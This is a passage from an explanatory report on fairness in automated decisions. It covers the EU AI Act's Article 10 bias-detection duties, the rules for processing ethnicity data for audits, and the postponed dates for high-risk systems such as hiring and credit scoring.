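New York's reliance on selection rates is not unusual. Bargh and colleagues observe that many legal and professional frameworks rely on demographic parity too.

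### The European Union

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act, as passed in 2024, requires developers of high-risk systems, including those used for hiring and credit scoring, to examine their data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination. They must also take steps to detect, prevent and reduce these biases. The Act does not prescribe equalized odds or any other statistical criterion, so a developer could use error rates, selection rates or another measure.

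To compare error rates between ethnic groups, a developer needs to know people's ethnicity, which EU law treats as especially sensitive data. Article 10 allowed developers of high-risk systems to process such data if this was strictly necessary to find and correct bias and synthetic or anonymous data would not be enough. They had to restrict access to the data, keep it from other organisations and delete it once they had corrected the bias. Sex and age are not in this specially protected category, so comparing men with women is easier.

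This exception suits an audit much better than it suits the 2016 procedure. An auditor can calculate error rates and then delete the sensitive data. A lender with a separate threshold for each ethnic group would have to ask every future applicant for their ethnicity and use it in the decision. Fairlearn's developers warn that this might count as direct discrimination, the EU's equivalent of disparate treatment.

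The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from August 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now apply from December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. Ragnedda and Ruiu want the EU to use the delay to strengthen its assessments of how these systems affect people's rights. The Act encourages organisations to involve the affected groups "where appropriate", and Ragnedda and Ruiu would make this compulsory for important public uses.
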